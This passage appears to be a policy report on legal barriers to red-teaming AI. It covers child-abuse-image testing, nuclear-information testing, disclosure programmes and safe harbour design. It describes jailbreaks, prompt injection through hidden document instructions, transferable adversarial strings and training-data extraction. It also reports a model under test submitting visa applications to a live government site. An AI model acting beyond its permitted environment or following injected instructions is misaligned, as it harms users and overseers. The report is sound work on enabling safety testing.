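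Online companies must report apparent child abuse material on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. They have limited protection from liability for reporting and preserving what they find, but not for making new images to test a model.

### How developers test without making the images

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews, found that legal risk is hindering red teaming at mainstream AI companies. Pfefferkorn, one of its authors, says some employees fear going to prison for doing their jobs. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection technology, says his team would test more if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. Some of these people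 want the law changed, but the statutes support their view of the legal risk.

The Grok scandal is weaker evidence. In December 2025, users got xAI's chatbot to produce sexualized images of real women and children. Pfefferkorn argued in an op-ed, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that fear of prosecution discourages companies from the testing that could prevent such failures. That may be true in general, but xAI did not need a red team to discover the danger, because people who trained Grok had told a reporter months earlier that they had seen many users request child abuse images.

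Developers have several partial substitutes for direct testing. One is to test separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity, without generating anything illegal. Thorn suggests that a model with both abilities can also produce sexual images of children, so a developer can treat such a model as dangerous.

A developer can also filter its training data to remove one of those abilities. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues tested filtering on a harmless combination. In preliminary results, they automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, but the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. Filtering may therefore leave the dangerous ability in place, and the developer cannot lawfully run the most direct test for it.

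Researchers at MIT and Thorn have developed a way to test, without generating any images, whether someone has specialized an open model to produce child abuse images. People specialize these models in a particular style or subject by adding small files to them. The researchers feed random data into an adapted model, record how the add-on changes its internal calculations, and stop before any picture forms. According to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, the method correctly identified every tested model that had been specialized to produce such images. A website could use it to decide which add-ons to host. But it detects specialization, so it would not show whether a determined user could get past the safeguards of an ordinary commercial model.

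Developers can also work with organizations legally allowed to handle the material. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate an image classifier released in November 2026. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The classifier improves detection, but it does not show what an image generator can produce. Relying on partners is also slow. Thorn's engineers told Mithani that when one of their models performs badly, they must wait for feedback from an organization authorized to view the images.

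### Proposals in Congress

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, tightly limited safe harbour for this testing. She has also suggested an executive order or a public letter from the Justice Department, similar to its 2022 policy on computer crime. A later administration could withdraw either. States cannot solve the problem alone. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possession, but a tester there could still face federal charges.

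The main danger of a safe harbour is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude independent researchers. She has also encountered the objection that Congress would be helping big technology companies when it ought to punish them. This objection is weak, because legal permission to test would remove a company's best excuse for releasing an unsafe model.

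Four bills introduced since 2025 come close to the subject, but none would protect a person who tests what a model can produce.

- **The PROACTIV AI Data Act** would have NIST write a framework for finding and removing child abuse images from training data. Developers who followed it would get limited protection from liability, according to LegisTrack, a bill tracker. Congress Docket's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) records no action since the bill went to a Senate committee in July 2025.
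- **The Safe Cloud Storage Act** would limit the liability of certain organizations that store this material for law enforcement. It passed the Senate on May 20, 2026, and then went to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).
- **The ENFORCE Act** would strengthen the law against people who make or share AI-generated material. It passed the Senate on December 16, 2025, but still needed House approval when Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* last reported on it.
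- **The SAFE KIDS Act** would require testing without protecting the testers. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, unveiled it in June 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require chatbot providers to undergo a yearly independent audit, including red teaming for risks to children. It would also forbid providers to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that depicts child sexual abuse. Complying with the bill's requirements, including the audits, would not be a defence to a criminal charge. An auditor who tested compliance with that ban by trying to make a chatbot produce such material could therefore commit a crime while carrying out a required audit.

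### Britain's authorized testers

In November 2025 the British government amended the Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers create, by regulation, defences to criminal charges for people they authorize to test AI models. An earlier draft allowed some testing of tools designed to generate child abuse images. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the new power also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government's reason, given in a policy paper, is that developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked without testing.

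Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* reports that the authorized testers may include technology companies and child safety charities. The UK government named the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, as a possible tester. It also promised to bring together experts to design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and protect the wellbeing of testers, who may have to look at what the model produces.

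The bill became law on April 29, 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives June 29 as the date it takes effect. The law gives ministers the power to create a defence, but a tester is protected only once ministers have made the regulations and authorized her, and only if she keeps to their conditions.

British authorization would also not change American law. If a British charity tested an American company's model and the model generated the images on servers in the United States, the company could still risk US prosecution. A British scheme will therefore work best when developers can supply a copy of the model to run in Britain.

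### Weapons knowledge

The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition has no exception for information that a private person works out from public sources, so on its face it could cover a model's answer even if the developer never had access to a secret document.

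The closest precedent is a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. A federal judge temporarily barred it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author had no security clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the Atomic Energy Act could constitutionally bar publication of material gathered this way.

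The Espionage Act protects national defence information more generally. Courts have usually limited it to information that the government holds closely, which excludes most of what a model learns from public web pages. A model connected to an agency's classified files could output information that the Act covers. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technical information to foreigners, even when it is not secret. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can count as exporting it to her country.

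| Law | Getting it from a model | Holding it | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | A crime if the tester intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Generally no separate crime for a private person, though the Espionage Act may apply | A crime if she intends such a result or has reason to believe it will follow |
| Espionage Act | A crime if she seeks defence information with that intent or reason to believe | Can be a crime to keep it willfully instead of handing it to an authorized official | Can be a crime to pass it willfully to someone not entitled to it |
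| Export controls | Generally not restricted for an American, but a developer may be exporting if its model answers a foreign tester | Generally not restricted for an American | May require a licence if the recipient is abroad or a foreign national |

An American tester who finds a dangerous answer, reports it only to the government and hands over her records therefore faces much less legal risk than someone testing for child abuse images. The main legal risk is in publishing the answer. Export rules generally exempt information that is already public, but an answer that a model has assembled from scattered sources may not appear in any publication.

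A researcher without classified knowledge may also be unable to tell whether a model's answer would help build a weapon or is confidently wrong, and officials who know cannot tell her. No exemption could fix this problem. Developers' bans on jailbreaking are another obstacle, and Stanford HAI points out that they apply even to research on threats to national security.

### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

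The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, has staff who can judge such answers. In April 2024 it began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and it later extended the work to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the exercise was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

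After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy or medicine. The cleared testers could not share the knowledge behind the list with Anthropic's uncleared engineers, but Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency prepared the list itself at a classification level that the company's technical staff could see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups.

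Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, so Anthropic did not have to give the government real users' conversations. The NNSA checked the results, and the classifier was right 96% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. That is about a dozen mistakes in 300 prompts. The figure does not separate missed dangers from false alarms, which have different consequences. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms could affect many students and engineers.

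In August 2025 Anthropic said it was using the classifier on some Claude traffic and that early data suggested it worked well. It also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public still cannot check what the NNSA's testers got the models to reveal, and the models they tested are now old. The case shows that the arrangement can produce a working safeguard, but it provides little evidence about how safe current models are.

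### Naming who may test

Testers need different things from the government for the two subjects. Testing an image generator for child abuse material requires no state secrets, so engineers at a developer or a charity could do it. They mainly lack permission. Congress could let a federal body authorize named testers, as Britain plans to, without building a government laboratory. NCMEC is an obvious candidate because it already handles these images, but Congress would have to make clear that NCMEC may also create them for tests.

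Testing whether AI models reveal nuclear weapons information requires classified knowledge as well as legal permission. Funding permanent staff with security clearances at the National Nuclear Security Administration would therefore achieve more than a legal exemption for outside researchers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers that also allow classified testing, so the two agencies could share access to models instead of negotiating for it separately.

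Both arrangements would leave out most independent researchers and give officials control over what the public learns. Officials could reduce the second problem by publishing which models they tested, when, and whether the developer fixed the flaws, while keeping the outputs secret. They would still depend on developers to volunteer, as Anthropic did, unless a purchase contract required the tests.

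## What vulnerability disclosure law and practice teach

Most AI testing involves nothing illegal to make or hold, and the tester mainly needs permission from the systems' owners. Over about twenty years, people in software security have worked out how owners can give that permission to strangers. An owner publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out in advance what outsiders may test and supplies the authorization the CFAA requires. Civilian federal agencies must now have one. These policies can already protect someone who finds a security flaw in an agency's chatbot, but they do little for someone who finds a trustworthiness flaw. They are also written on the assumption that somebody can fix the reported flaw.

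### From lawsuits to bounties

In August 2008 three MIT students planned to describe weaknesses in Boston's subway fare cards at DEF CON. The transit authority sued them under the CFAA, and a federal judge barred the talk the day before they were due to give it. The order did little to keep the weaknesses secret, because the conference had already handed out the students' slides and the authority itself made public, in a court filing, a confidential report they had written for it. Ten days later another judge lifted the order. He thought the claim would probably fail because the part of the act the authority relied on covers sending harmful code to a computer, not giving a talk. By the end of the year the authority had dropped the case and agreed to work with the students.

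Some software companies were by then starting to pay for such reports instead of suing over them. The federal government followed in 2016 with Hack the Pentagon, its first bug bounty. HackerOne ran the programme, which let outsiders attack five public Pentagon websites, including defense.gov, for 24 days in April and May. Sensitive internal systems were off limits. Participants had to register, be eligible to work in the United States and not appear on a Treasury sanctions list. Anyone due a payment also had to pass a background check.

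More than 1,400 people registered, and about 250 of them sent in at least one report. The Pentagon accepted 138 reports as valid, new and eligible for payment. The exercise cost about $150,000, or just under $1,100 per accepted report, and roughly half the total went on prizes. Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, said that hiring a company for a similar audit would have cost more than $1 million. That was the sponsor's own estimate, and an audit would also have recorded the failed attacks.

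Hack the Pentagon gave researchers permission to test only while the contest ran. In November 2016 the Pentagon published a standing disclosure policy, which paid nothing but let anyone test its public websites at any time. In 2021 it extended the policy to all its publicly accessible information systems, and by March 2024 its Cyber Crime Center had processed 50,000 reports. The unpaid policy is less well known than the contest, but it has been far more productive and is a closer model for protecting uninvited AI testers.

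### The Justice Department's 2017 framework

In July 2017 the Justice Department's computer crime section published a framework for organizations that wanted a disclosure programme for their online systems. It is voluntary and gives nobody immunity. Under it, an organization first decides which systems and data to open, which methods to forbid, and whether a cloud provider or other third party must also consent. It then names a contact for reports and describes the permitted conduct in plain language. A tester who keeps to that description can cite it as evidence that her access was authorized if anyone accuses her otherwise.

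The framework also suggests that an organization promise not to "pursue civil action for accidental, good faith violations of its policy" or report such violations to the police. This protection matters in AI testing because a tester often cannot predict what a model will return.

The Justice Department wrote its vulnerability disclosure framework for security flaws. In late 2024 it announced plans to extend the framework to AI, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy described the Department as exploring protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose AI flaws. It is unclear whether the Department ever published a revised framework. Without one, an organization can still include AI testing in its own policy, but it has no federal model to copy, and a cautious lawyer may prefer to leave AI testing out.

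### What civilian agencies must promise

In September 2020, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which required civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy within 180 days and extend it to all their internet-accessible systems within two years. The directive does not apply to national security systems or to certain systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

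Each policy must commit the agency not to "recommend or pursue legal action" over research that it concludes was a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and to treat that research as authorized. The second promise is more valuable because authorization bears directly on whether the researcher committed an offence under the CFAA, so it would help her even if a prosecutor ignored the agency's wishes. Its weakness is that the agency decides who acted in good faith, much as Anthropic does under its own policy.

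The directive also restricts the conditions an agency can set. An agency must authorize testing by the general public, so it could not copy Hack the Pentagon's entry requirements. It must also accept anonymous reports. It may ask a researcher to delay publication for a reasonable time, but CISA considers that a delay starts to become unreasonable after 90 days, and an agency should not try to prevent publication once it has fixed the flaw. Agencies must also keep these reports out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or law enforcement use. Researchers can therefore report a flaw without worrying that the government will keep it secret to exploit it. A reporting channel for jailbreaks would need the same rule, because an intelligence agency might well want to keep secret a way past a foreign company's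 safeguards.

Agencies can still forbid particular kinds of test. CISA's template rules out physical break-ins, social engineering (tricking staff) and attacks that overload a system. Agencies don't have to pay for reports or fix flaws by a fixed date, but they must set target times and report their performance to CISA every quarter. They must also forbid researchers to pass on any personal information they find.

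CISA launched a shared platform for receiving vulnerability reports in July 2021, and early results were encouraging. According to The Record, 40 agency programmes joined it, and it received more than 1,300 valid reports in its first 18 months. SC Media's *CISA* adds that agencies had fixed 1,119 of these flaws, about 85%, and took 38 days on average to fix or otherwise address reported flaws. CISA estimated the savings in response and recovery costs at up to $4.35 million, but this figure depends on guesses about attacks that never happened. The repair rate is stronger evidence because it shows that agencies acted on most of what outsiders reported, although it covers ordinary software and is now several years old. CISA (2025) committed to funding the platform only through February 2025.

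The approach has also spread abroad. In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on running disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

### Whether agency policies cover AI systems

Agency policies cover many AI systems by implication. The directive applies to systems reachable from the internet, whatever technology they use, and an agency must include every system launched since it published its policy. A policy that lists an agency's whole web domain therefore covers a chatbot on that domain. The Pentagon's policy would cover a public military chatbot for the same reason.

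Authorizing tests of the benefits chatbot is more complicated because a contractor is involved. An agency cannot authorize tests on a provider's cloud or software unless the provider agrees, and the directive gives the agency no power to require agreement. CISA suggests asking who would have to fix a flaw in the system. If the agency's own staff would fix it, the system should usually be in scope, but if a vendor would, the agency needs the vendor's consent first. The agency could have made consent to outside testing a term of the contract when it bought the chatbot.

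If the contractor did consent, the policy would probably cover the hidden instructions in step (b), because they expose a security flaw, provided the researcher stopped when she saw the other applicant's record and reported it. It probably wouldn't cover the jailbreaks in step (a), because CISA describes good-faith research as accessing a system "solely" to test for or investigate a security flaw or vulnerability, and racist answers don't easily count as either. The template also excludes "non-technical vulnerability testing", and a lawyer could argue that talking a chatbot into misbehaving is non-technical. CISA wrote that phrase in 2020 without chatbots in mind, and a short amendment could settle the point.

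When the researcher publishes in step (d), the policy would protect her better than most company promises do. The agency could ask her to delay publication, but unlike Anthropic's rules, the policy would not let it require her silence until it gave written consent.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars lawsuits against private parties for sharing "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures in the way the act prescribes. Companies had been reluctant to warn the government or each other about attacks because they feared privacy suits, antitrust claims and attention from regulators. An indicator can be a security flaw, a method of exploiting one, or evidence that an attacker is probing a network. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. To keep the protection when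 sending indicators electronically to the federal government, it must generally use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

The act counts individuals as private entities, so a researcher who reported a prompt injection flaw might be able to rely on it. But it would protect her only for sharing the information. The act lets private parties monitor their own systems, or other people's with written consent, and it does not excuse an outsider who broke into a system to find the flaw.

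Trustworthiness flaws mostly fall outside the act because it covers only information shared for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information from a security threat or flaw. Hiring software that ranks applicants by race may harm them, but it does not make the employer's network less secure. The act's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes any action that only violates consumer terms of service, as many jailbreaks do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has described the act's renewal as a chance to close this gap.

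Congress has struggled even to renew the act unchanged. As of December 8, 2026, the act was due to expire on December 11, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). It had already lapsed several times in two years. A bipartisan House spending bill introduced on December 8 would extend it to March 19, 2027. Industry groups want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee until the new Congress, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. If the act expires, it will still protect information shared while it was in force, but a company deciding whether to report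 a flaw next month can't be sure of that protection.

### The White House's request to regulators

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration changed its mind about how to make AI companies report incidents. In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI creators liable for what they build, according to Bracken's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

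In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and putting a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

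At a closed meeting on November 12, the task force asked agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report serious incidents. It argued that the old standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 金融界, attributes this account to a single official, who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private.

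A White House memo followed on December 7, telling agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, including of incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create. Companies must still fix the flaws they report, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*.

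The memo is broader than the November request because it does not single out AI companies. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean-language report, describes it as covering individuals as well as companies that discover and report security flaws or incidents. If so, an agency could use its review to protect independent researchers who contact it. But a presidential memo can only direct federal agencies, so it cannot stop a developer from suing a tester, bind a state prosecutor or amend the CFAA. Like the 2015 act, the memo concerns cybersecurity, so it leaves the same gap for trustworthiness flaws.

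### A reporting system for AI flaws

A person who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually work out where to report it. The practice for AI is less settled, and a tester may email one company, post a screenshot or tell only friends. In 2025, Longpre and more than thirty co-authors from fields including software security, machine learning and law proposed a system for reporting AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

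Disclosure starts with a standard report form. The tester identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the behaviour, names the policy or expectation it violates, and describes how often it happens and whom it might harm. Frequency matters more than in ordinary software because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A report that a model failed 12 times in 100 attempts is more useful than a screenshot of one bad answer, because the developer can check the failure rate and tell whether a later change helped.

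The paper also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and legally protect testers who follow agreed rules. Its most original proposal is a coordination centre that would send each report to everyone the flaw may affect, including other developers and the companies that build products on their models. Software security has had a body like this since 1988, when the Pentagon's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center after a worm disabled thousands of computers.

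The proposal is based on experience with software and on past AI cases, and includes no trial of whether the form or the centre would get flaws fixed faster. The form would be easy to try, but the centre would be harder to set up because developers would have to trust it with working attacks on their products.

### Where AI differs from ordinary software

The 90-day norm is meant to give a company time to write a patch, but some AI flaws don't have one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that a simple repetitive request could make ChatGPT output passages it had memorized in training, including personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI could block that request, but the researchers pointed out that this would not remove the underlying memorization.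 Removing it might mean retraining the model on different data.

A deadline is still useful in such a case. Without one, a developer could keep an embarrassing flaw secret until it was fixed, which might never happen. But publishing everything on day 90 could give criminals a working attack that nobody can stop. As with open exercises, the tester could hold back the exact prompts for longer, but still publish the flaw's existence, frequency and effects at the deadline so that customers can decide what to connect to the model.

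One AI flaw can also affect many models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to develop strings of text that defeated safety training, then tried the strings on commercial models they could not inspect. The best version worked 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 2% of the time on Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but the results show why a tester may not know whom to warn. Companies can check whether their products contain a flawed piece of shared software, but someone has to try a jailbreak on each model to learn whether it works, and each developer's terms may forbid the tester to do so.

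Computer security faced a similar problem in 2017, when researchers privately told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of most modern processors. The companies coordinated in secret for about six months, but the news leaked several days early. Intel had not told the government's computer emergency team beforehand. The patches slowed some machines, and fully fixing Spectre required new chips. Coordinated disclosure can therefore cope with a shared flaw that has no clean fix, but it took a great deal of work by a small number of large companies, and that would be hard to repeat for every jailbreak.

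The severity of AI flaws is also hard to rate. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much they harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This works for some AI flaws. In 2025 Microsoft rated a flaw in its Copilot assistant at 9.3, because an attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant leak company data without the user clicking on anything. But a flaw that doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero, however badly it hurts people, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could rank below a trivial software bug. Developers have their own scales for harmful outputs but don't share one, and reasonable people will disagree about whether occasionally giving harmful answers about poisons is worse than frequent racial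 bias.

The division between developer and operator causes more practical trouble. In the benefits chatbot, the leak in step (b) had two causes. The model followed instructions hidden in a document, which is the developer's problem, and the contractor had let the model read other applicants' files, which is the contractor's. The developer could argue that no model resists every such attack and that the contractor should have restricted access, while the contractor could argue that it bought a model advertised as safe. CISA's question of who would have to fix the flaw therefore has no single answer, although the directive requires agencies to have a way of passing security concerns to their vendors. The contractor should probably act first, since it can cut off access to the files in an afternoon, and the developer might need months to make the model more resistant.

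### Too many reports

Disclosure also fails when nobody has time to deal with the reports. AI has made this problem much worse for ordinary software. In June 2026 CISA officials wrote that AI was "vastly increasing the pace" at which people discover flaws, according to CyberScoop. They cited Verizon's finding that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Less urgent reports probably fared worse, since attackers were already known to exploit the flaws on this list.

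Bad reports take up time too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of plausible but worthless reports written with AI. Dropping the reward removed one reason to send such reports, but also one reason for skilled people to look for real flaws.

CISA has responded with more automation. In August 2026, it worked with the Treasury to launch Gold Eagle, a tool to identify duplicate reports and help confirm genuine ones, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a month later CISA was moving to a more automated platform for coordinating reports.

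Duplicate reports will be harder to spot for AI models than for ordinary software, where two people who report the same bug can usually point to the same faulty code. If two people jailbreak a model with different stories, they may have found one weakness or two, and the developer may not know which until it tries a fix. The roughly 62,000 successful attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 contest would have overwhelmed most security teams if each had arrived as a separate report. A programme could group reports by technique and deal first with those that expose personal data or make an agent take harmful action. It could also ask testers to show how often an attack works, which would discourage them from reporting every odd answer.

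People still have to read the reports. The federal platform's contractors checked whether reports were valid before passing them to agencies, which probably helped the agencies fix so many of the flaws. An agency that invites the public to test its chatbot should pay for the same screening, and for engineers to fix what is found, before it spends money on prizes.

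## What a legal safe harbour for AI researchers would have to say

A safe harbour is useful only if a researcher can tell before she starts whether her test will qualify. Present protections often leave this unclear, because they cover only security flaws or let a company decide afterwards whether she acted in good faith. A better safe harbour would protect anyone who tests carefully, cover trustworthiness flaws as well, and bar both private lawsuits and prosecutions. No American proposal so far does all of this. Foreign laws offer some tested wording, but they also show how one bad condition can remove most of the protection.

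### Who qualifies

A law can protect anyone who meets its conditions, or only people approved in advance. Britain has leaned towards advance approval. In December 2025, its security minister promised to add a defence for researchers to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the British counterpart of the CFAA. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the defence under discussion in May 2026 would cover only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 security workers.

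Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that such rules would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Her objection is stronger for AI, where the best person to test a medical chatbot may be a nurse with no security qualification. Companies can be just as narrow in whom they approve. In September 2026 OpenAI and Google both restricted advanced hacking capabilities to users they had vetted, and neither published its criteria, according to the September 6 issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io.

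Belgium and Portugal protect anyone who meets the conditions. A December 2025 decree added Portugal's exception to its cybercrime law, and it excludes people who seek an economic advantage beyond normal pay for their work. This excludes extortionists, but bounty hunters may be unsure whether a prize counts as normal pay. A clearer rule would forbid demanding money for silence and allow any reward the system's owner has offered.

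Registration does make sense for protecting researchers' accounts from bans, because a developer has to decide whether to ban an account before anyone can examine the researcher's conduct. Stanford HAI therefore limits that protection to researchers vetted by a credible reviewer.

Even a registered tester may need to hide her identity from the system she is testing, because an operator who recognizes an auditor can have the system give her better answers. A New York bill that had passed both chambers by August 2026 would require crawlers on news sites to identify their operator and purpose. The August 10 issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) objects that researchers cannot study discrimination while identifying themselves. A researcher could instead register with a university or an independent reviewer, which would reveal her account name only if a dispute arose.

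### Which systems

The narrowest option covers only copies the researcher runs herself, as the Section 1201 exemption mostly does. This leaves out hosted products such as the benefits chatbot. Another option is to let owners list the systems open to testing, as vulnerability disclosure policies do, but an owner can leave its worst system off the list. Rules that require prior permission can also be vague about what counts as permission. *Protect Good Faith Security Research Globally in Proposed UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), an appeal by security researchers, warns that broad and undefined rules of this kind deter good-faith work.

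Latvia's defence ministry proposed a wider rule in July 2026. Its draft would let researchers probe the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure without prior permission. Under the explanatory note, an organization cannot use programme terms to narrow that right. Belgium also lets researchers test without permission, except at sensitive bodies such as the intelligence services and the police, which must agree in writing beforehand.

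An American law could cover any AI system the public can use, except live systems where a disruption could quickly injure someone, such as one that dispatches ambulances. Operators of exempt systems could offer a copy for testing. The law would also have to cover every part of a system, including those supplied by a contractor, a cloud host or the model's developer. If it mentioned only the operator's system, each of these suppliers could argue that its part was off limits.

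### Which flaws

Prosecutors and agencies already use the term "security flaws", so a safe harbour limited to them would be familiar. But it would exclude much of what people most want to know about AI. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, researchers also test for problems such as fake intimate images, inaccuracy, discrimination, toxic content and copyright infringement, and current protections may not cover that work.

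The Hacking Policy Council's broader term, "trustworthiness", drew complaints that it had no limit. Stanford HAI defines a flaw partly by what a company's own policies prohibit, which a researcher can at least look up. But the company writes those policies, and usage policies mostly restrict what users may ask for. They might not mention a hiring tool that ranks applicants by race without being asked to.

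It would be safer to define a flaw by its effect, as any behaviour of an AI system that exposes data, defeats a safeguard, or could wrongly harm the people who use the system or whom it affects. The law could then list examples, including discrimination and dangerous advice. The phrase "or whom it affects" would cover the job applicants, whom HackerOne's wording may leave out. People could still dispute borderline cases, such as whether a chatbot's political slant harms anyone. These disputes would matter less if the other clauses required researchers to use careful methods, because a careful test of a trivial flaw does little damage.

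Illegal material needs separate treatment. A general safe harbour should state that it does not permit anyone to generate sexual images of children, so that nobody mistakenly relies on it to do so.

### Which acts

The most important choice is whether to judge a test by the researcher's conduct or by its results. Latvia's draft shows the danger of judging by results. It protects only actions that are necessary to find, verify and report a flaw, that place no disproportionate burden on the system, and that do not endanger its security, data or operation. "Good faith" appears in the explanatory note but not in the rule. *Policy Pulse* points out that a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed.

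AI makes outcomes even harder to control, because a model's answers vary. The July 2026 guidance from CISA and its foreign partners uses a better test, which is whether the researcher made a "good-faith effort to comply" with the rules. *Policy Pulse* suggests that Latvia add the researcher's intent to its rule and treat a bad outcome as evidence that the researcher can rebut.

Portugal also lists forbidden techniques, including phishing, social engineering, password theft, malware, attacks that overload a system and the deliberate alteration of data. Such a list gives researchers certainty, but an American drafter could not copy it unchanged, because jailbreaking often means telling a chatbot a false story, which a hostile lawyer might call social engineering. A document with hidden instructions might also count as malware. The law should define social engineering as deceiving a person,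 and should permit prompt injection against a system's own tools if the tester designs it to do no lasting harm.

A safe harbour would also have to set how far a researcher may go after finding a flaw. Under the British plan, she would have to stop as soon as she identified one, so she could not confirm it was real or judge its severity. Industry professionals told The Record that this would make reports nearly worthless, because owners usually want proof. The rule would suit AI particularly badly, because a useful report includes a failure rate. The law could let her repeat an attack often enough to measure that rate, while requiring her to use invented data and to stop if anyone else's data appears.

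Step (c) in the benefits example, opening a second account after a ban, is harder. A safe harbour that always allowed it would prevent an operator from removing someone who is overloading its service, but one that never allowed it would let an operator end any audit by banning the auditor. A reasonable compromise would require the researcher to stop when she receives a written demand, but give her a quick appeal to someone independent of the operator. The demand would lapse if the operator could not point to actual or likely harm.

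### Other people's data

A flat ban on viewing personal data would remove protection when the researcher in step (b) most needs it, because she may not know that the chatbot will return a stranger's record until it does. Letting her collect whatever proved her point would treat the stranger as a test subject. Belgium takes a middle course, allowing only what is necessary and proportionate to verify that the flaw exists. Johnson found that Anthropic's policy similarly allows only actions "minimally required" to prove a flaw.

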